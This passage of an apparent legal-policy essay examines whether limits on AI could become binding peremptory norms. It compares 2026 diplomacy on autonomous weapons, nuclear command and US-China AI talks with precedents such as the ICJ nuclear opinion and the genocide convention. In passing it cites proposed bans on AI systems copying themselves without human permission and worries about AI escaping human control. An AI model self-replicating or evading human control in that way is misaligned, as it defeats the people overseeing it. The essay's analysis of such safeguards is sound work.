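There is even less evidence for the second step. Two allies might, for example, sign a treaty to connect their arsenals to one automatic system that would fire if both capitals stopped communicating. Many governments would be appalled, but none seems to have said that such a treaty would be void.

States also haven't settled what "human control" means. The Lima accounts covered only the decision to use the weapons, while the resolution concerns the wider systems of command and communication. An officer's approval may be a formality if he has a few minutes to act and his computer has never been wrong before.

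The rule would have a much stronger claim if all nine nuclear-armed states declared in one text that it already binds them legally. A treaty could then define "control", but states would still have to say, as they have about torture, that no agreement between states can override the rule. All of this is possible, but so far states have only made promises.

### Red lines and killer robots

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Their examples included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons and on allowing systems to copy themselves without human permission.

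The signatories are not states, so their call does not count toward either step of the test, though campaigners have often persuaded governments to start making law. Some of the proposed limits are closer to existing law than others. States have already banned biological weapons, so a ban on designing them with AI would add little in principle. A ban on self-copying systems would be new, and it would need rules on what states must do about such systems.

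By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted, and they were divided over much milder proposals. In late November a UN committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI, but only by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). If states cannot agree on where to discuss AI, they are a long way from a norm accepted by the community of states as a whole.

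A limit on autonomous weapons has much more support. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. In October 2026, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations. The convention's members met the following month and agreed to spend another two years working out an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the members left open whether the instrument would be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

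Midway through the November conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), compared with the 163 that voted for the UN resolution in October. The gap is partly because the convention has fewer members than the UN, but voting for a resolution also commits a government to less than supporting a treaty does.

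The convention works by consensus, so a few members can block progress, and Human Rights Watch accuses some of doing so for years (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Several of the states that matter most are reluctant. Russia, North Korea and Belarus voted against an earlier General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and China, India, Israel, Turkey and Ukraine were among those that abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The United States voted for that resolution, but in November 2025 it and Russia opposed a broader one on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5 (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

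The same convention produced a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had deployed them widely. That precedent is encouraging, but few generals thought those lasers would win wars, while many now think autonomous drones will. Even a successful treaty might not lead to a peremptory norm. The ILC's list contains no ban on a specific weapon, not even on chemical weapons, which nearly every state has renounced by treaty.

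### How nuclear weapons escaped a ban

The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its advisory opinion of July 1996, the Court called many rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible" and found that using nuclear weapons could hardly be compatible with them. But it said it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that passage, and the president's casting vote carried it.

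The exception is hard to defend. Judge Guillaume observed, in a passage that Škiljan quotes, that states argued before the Court as though the right to use force and the rules on how to use it were independent. Judge Weeramantry, dissenting, called it "a total non-sequitur" to infer from a right to fight that a state may break the rules of war. The Court declined to say whether the rules it had called intransgressible were peremptory, but the ILC later concluded that they were. If so, a state cannot set them aside even to save itself, which is the conclusion the Court had avoided.

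An AI power could reason as the nuclear-armed states did. It might accept that its weapons must spare civilians but argue that it cannot give up a system its survival depends on.

The judges also found that deterrence, which means threatening to use nuclear weapons to prevent an attack, had kept a customary ban on the weapons from forming. For decades most of the General Assembly had voted for resolutions that called their use illegal, but the nuclear-armed states and many of their allies kept relying on deterrence. Because there was no customary ban, the Court did not have to decide whether such a ban would be peremptory.

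Non-nuclear states then tried a treaty. In 2017, 122 of them adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. By July 2026 it had 75 parties, according to Škiljan, none of which has nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of its adoption that they did not intend ever to join. In 2018 they, China and Russia also rejected any claim that the treaty was contributing to customary law, building a record as persistent objectors before any customary rule had formed.

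Annual votes have not changed this. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee backed a Japanese resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. Jiji Press reports in *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) that the Assembly has approved such a text for 33 years in a row.

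### Can a majority be representative without them?

A limit on AI could in principle become a peremptory norm, because the ILC's test requires support from different regions, legal systems and cultures but not from every state. South Africa, for example, could not block the ban on apartheid. No norm could restrain the owners of a technology against their will if they had a veto.

However, the nuclear-armed states have a respectable argument at the first step. In 1969 the ICJ said that the practice behind a new customary rule should include that of "States whose interests are specially affected". The nuclear-armed states argue that a weapons ban affects nobody more than the states that would lose the weapons. Similarly, a landlocked country has little practice to contribute to the law on fishing.

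In his 1996 dissent from the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, Judge Shahabuddeen argued that when a weapon could destroy every state, whether a state is specially affected depends on the consequences of using it, not on who owns it. By that standard, Kenya or Peru has as much right as the United States to be counted as specially affected. The same would hold for an AI that might escape human control.

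Shahabuddeen probably has the stronger legal argument, at least for dangers that cross borders. But the size of the group outside the majority matters too. South Africa stood almost alone, whereas the nine nuclear-armed states govern nearly half the world's population and come from Asia, Europe, North America and the Middle East. A majority that leaves out all nine lacks much of the world's range of legal systems and cultures. The United States and China are only two states, so a majority without them would be easier to call representative.

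Such a majority could make a ban on some form of AI legally respectable without making it effective. Most of the states bound by it would lack the means to break it, and the rest would deny that it existed. The ban might still do some good by embarrassing those governments, giving their own courts and engineers something to cite, and discouraging smaller states from helping them. Nuclear weapons carry a similar stigma, and no one has used one in war since 1945. But fear of retaliation explains much of that restraint, and the stigma has not persuaded any of the nine nuclear-armed states to join the treaty banning the weapons.

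### Dialogues, accords and a television interview

Most of what governments did about AI in 2026 falls well short of even ordinary law. The White House accord of 29 September, for example, is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. No other government took part. The accord may improve those companies' habits, but it is not evidence of what the community of states accepts.

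Two states, the United States and China, agreed in September to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American official text refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which quotes both. Neither text forbids anything. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the talks would also cover how to test advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

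Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had called for joint work to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

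If Bessent's account is right, the promise is wider than the one made in Lima, because it also covers conventional operations. It is also vaguer, because a human who orders a campaign and leaves every later choice to machines is arguably "involved". Bessent was also describing a bargain between two leaders that either of them can drop, which is close to the opposite of a peremptory norm.

On the same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). This position is a direct obstacle to a peremptory limit on AI, because a peremptory norm has to apply to all states. The United States seems willing to make promises to China that it would not accept as a rule for all states.

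Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a separate meeting, where the three agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, and they used the same statement to criticise the International Criminal Court. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. Leaders have repeated it for four decades, but no nuclear-armed state treats it as a legal ban on using the weapons. The promise of human control could easily be repeated for just as long without states treating it as legally binding.

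### Sixty years, or five months

Earlier norms took a long time to get from a first resolution to recognition by the ICJ.

| Norm | General Assembly resolution | Treaty adopted | ICJ calls it peremptory | Years from resolution to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on genocide | 1946 | 1948 | 2006 | 60 |
| Ban on torture | 1948 | 1966 | 2012 | 64 |
| Self-determination | 1960 | 1966 | 2024 | 64 |

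The last column exaggerates the delay, because the Court avoided the term for decades and can only rule on the cases it gets. In the 1960s the ILC was already citing genocide as an example of a peremptory norm. Even twenty years would be slow for AI. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released, and their new mandate runs until late 2028.

The usual reply is that law can move quickly after a shock. The lawyer Raphael Lemkin published the word "genocide" in 1944, and states adopted a convention against it four years later. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led within a year to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and five months later states adopted a treaty requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. The US–China incident channel could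 grow into something similar after a serious AI accident.

Custom can also form quickly if state practice is extensive and virtually uniform, as the ICJ said in 1969. Within ten years of the first satellite, states had settled the basic law of outer space, including a ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit. They could do so because both space powers wanted those rules.

But the examples are mostly treaties, and a treaty on reporting accidents is far easier to accept than a permanent ban. How quickly governments agree after a shock also depends on preparation. Lemkin had been working on the idea since 1933, and the drafters of the Chernobyl treaty could build on guidelines that the UN's nuclear agency had already issued. A shock can also make governments want fewer restraints, as the September 2001 attacks did with torture. And an AI accident might be too small to make governments act, or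 so large that no one survives to write the law.

Hiroshima is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a shock will produce a ban. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, called for eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals. The United States then proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, but wanted the controls in place before it gave up its own bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs eliminated first and was building one itself. The talks failed, and by 1949 both countries had atomic weapons.

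The genocide convention came out of the same war and the same Assembly. Governments could sign it without giving up anything they would admit to wanting. A ban on the most capable AI would require the leading powers to give up an advantage, as the atomic proposals would have. A rule that humans must decide on nuclear launches would require them to give up much less, so it has a better chance of becoming law quickly if a machine ever comes close to starting a nuclear war.
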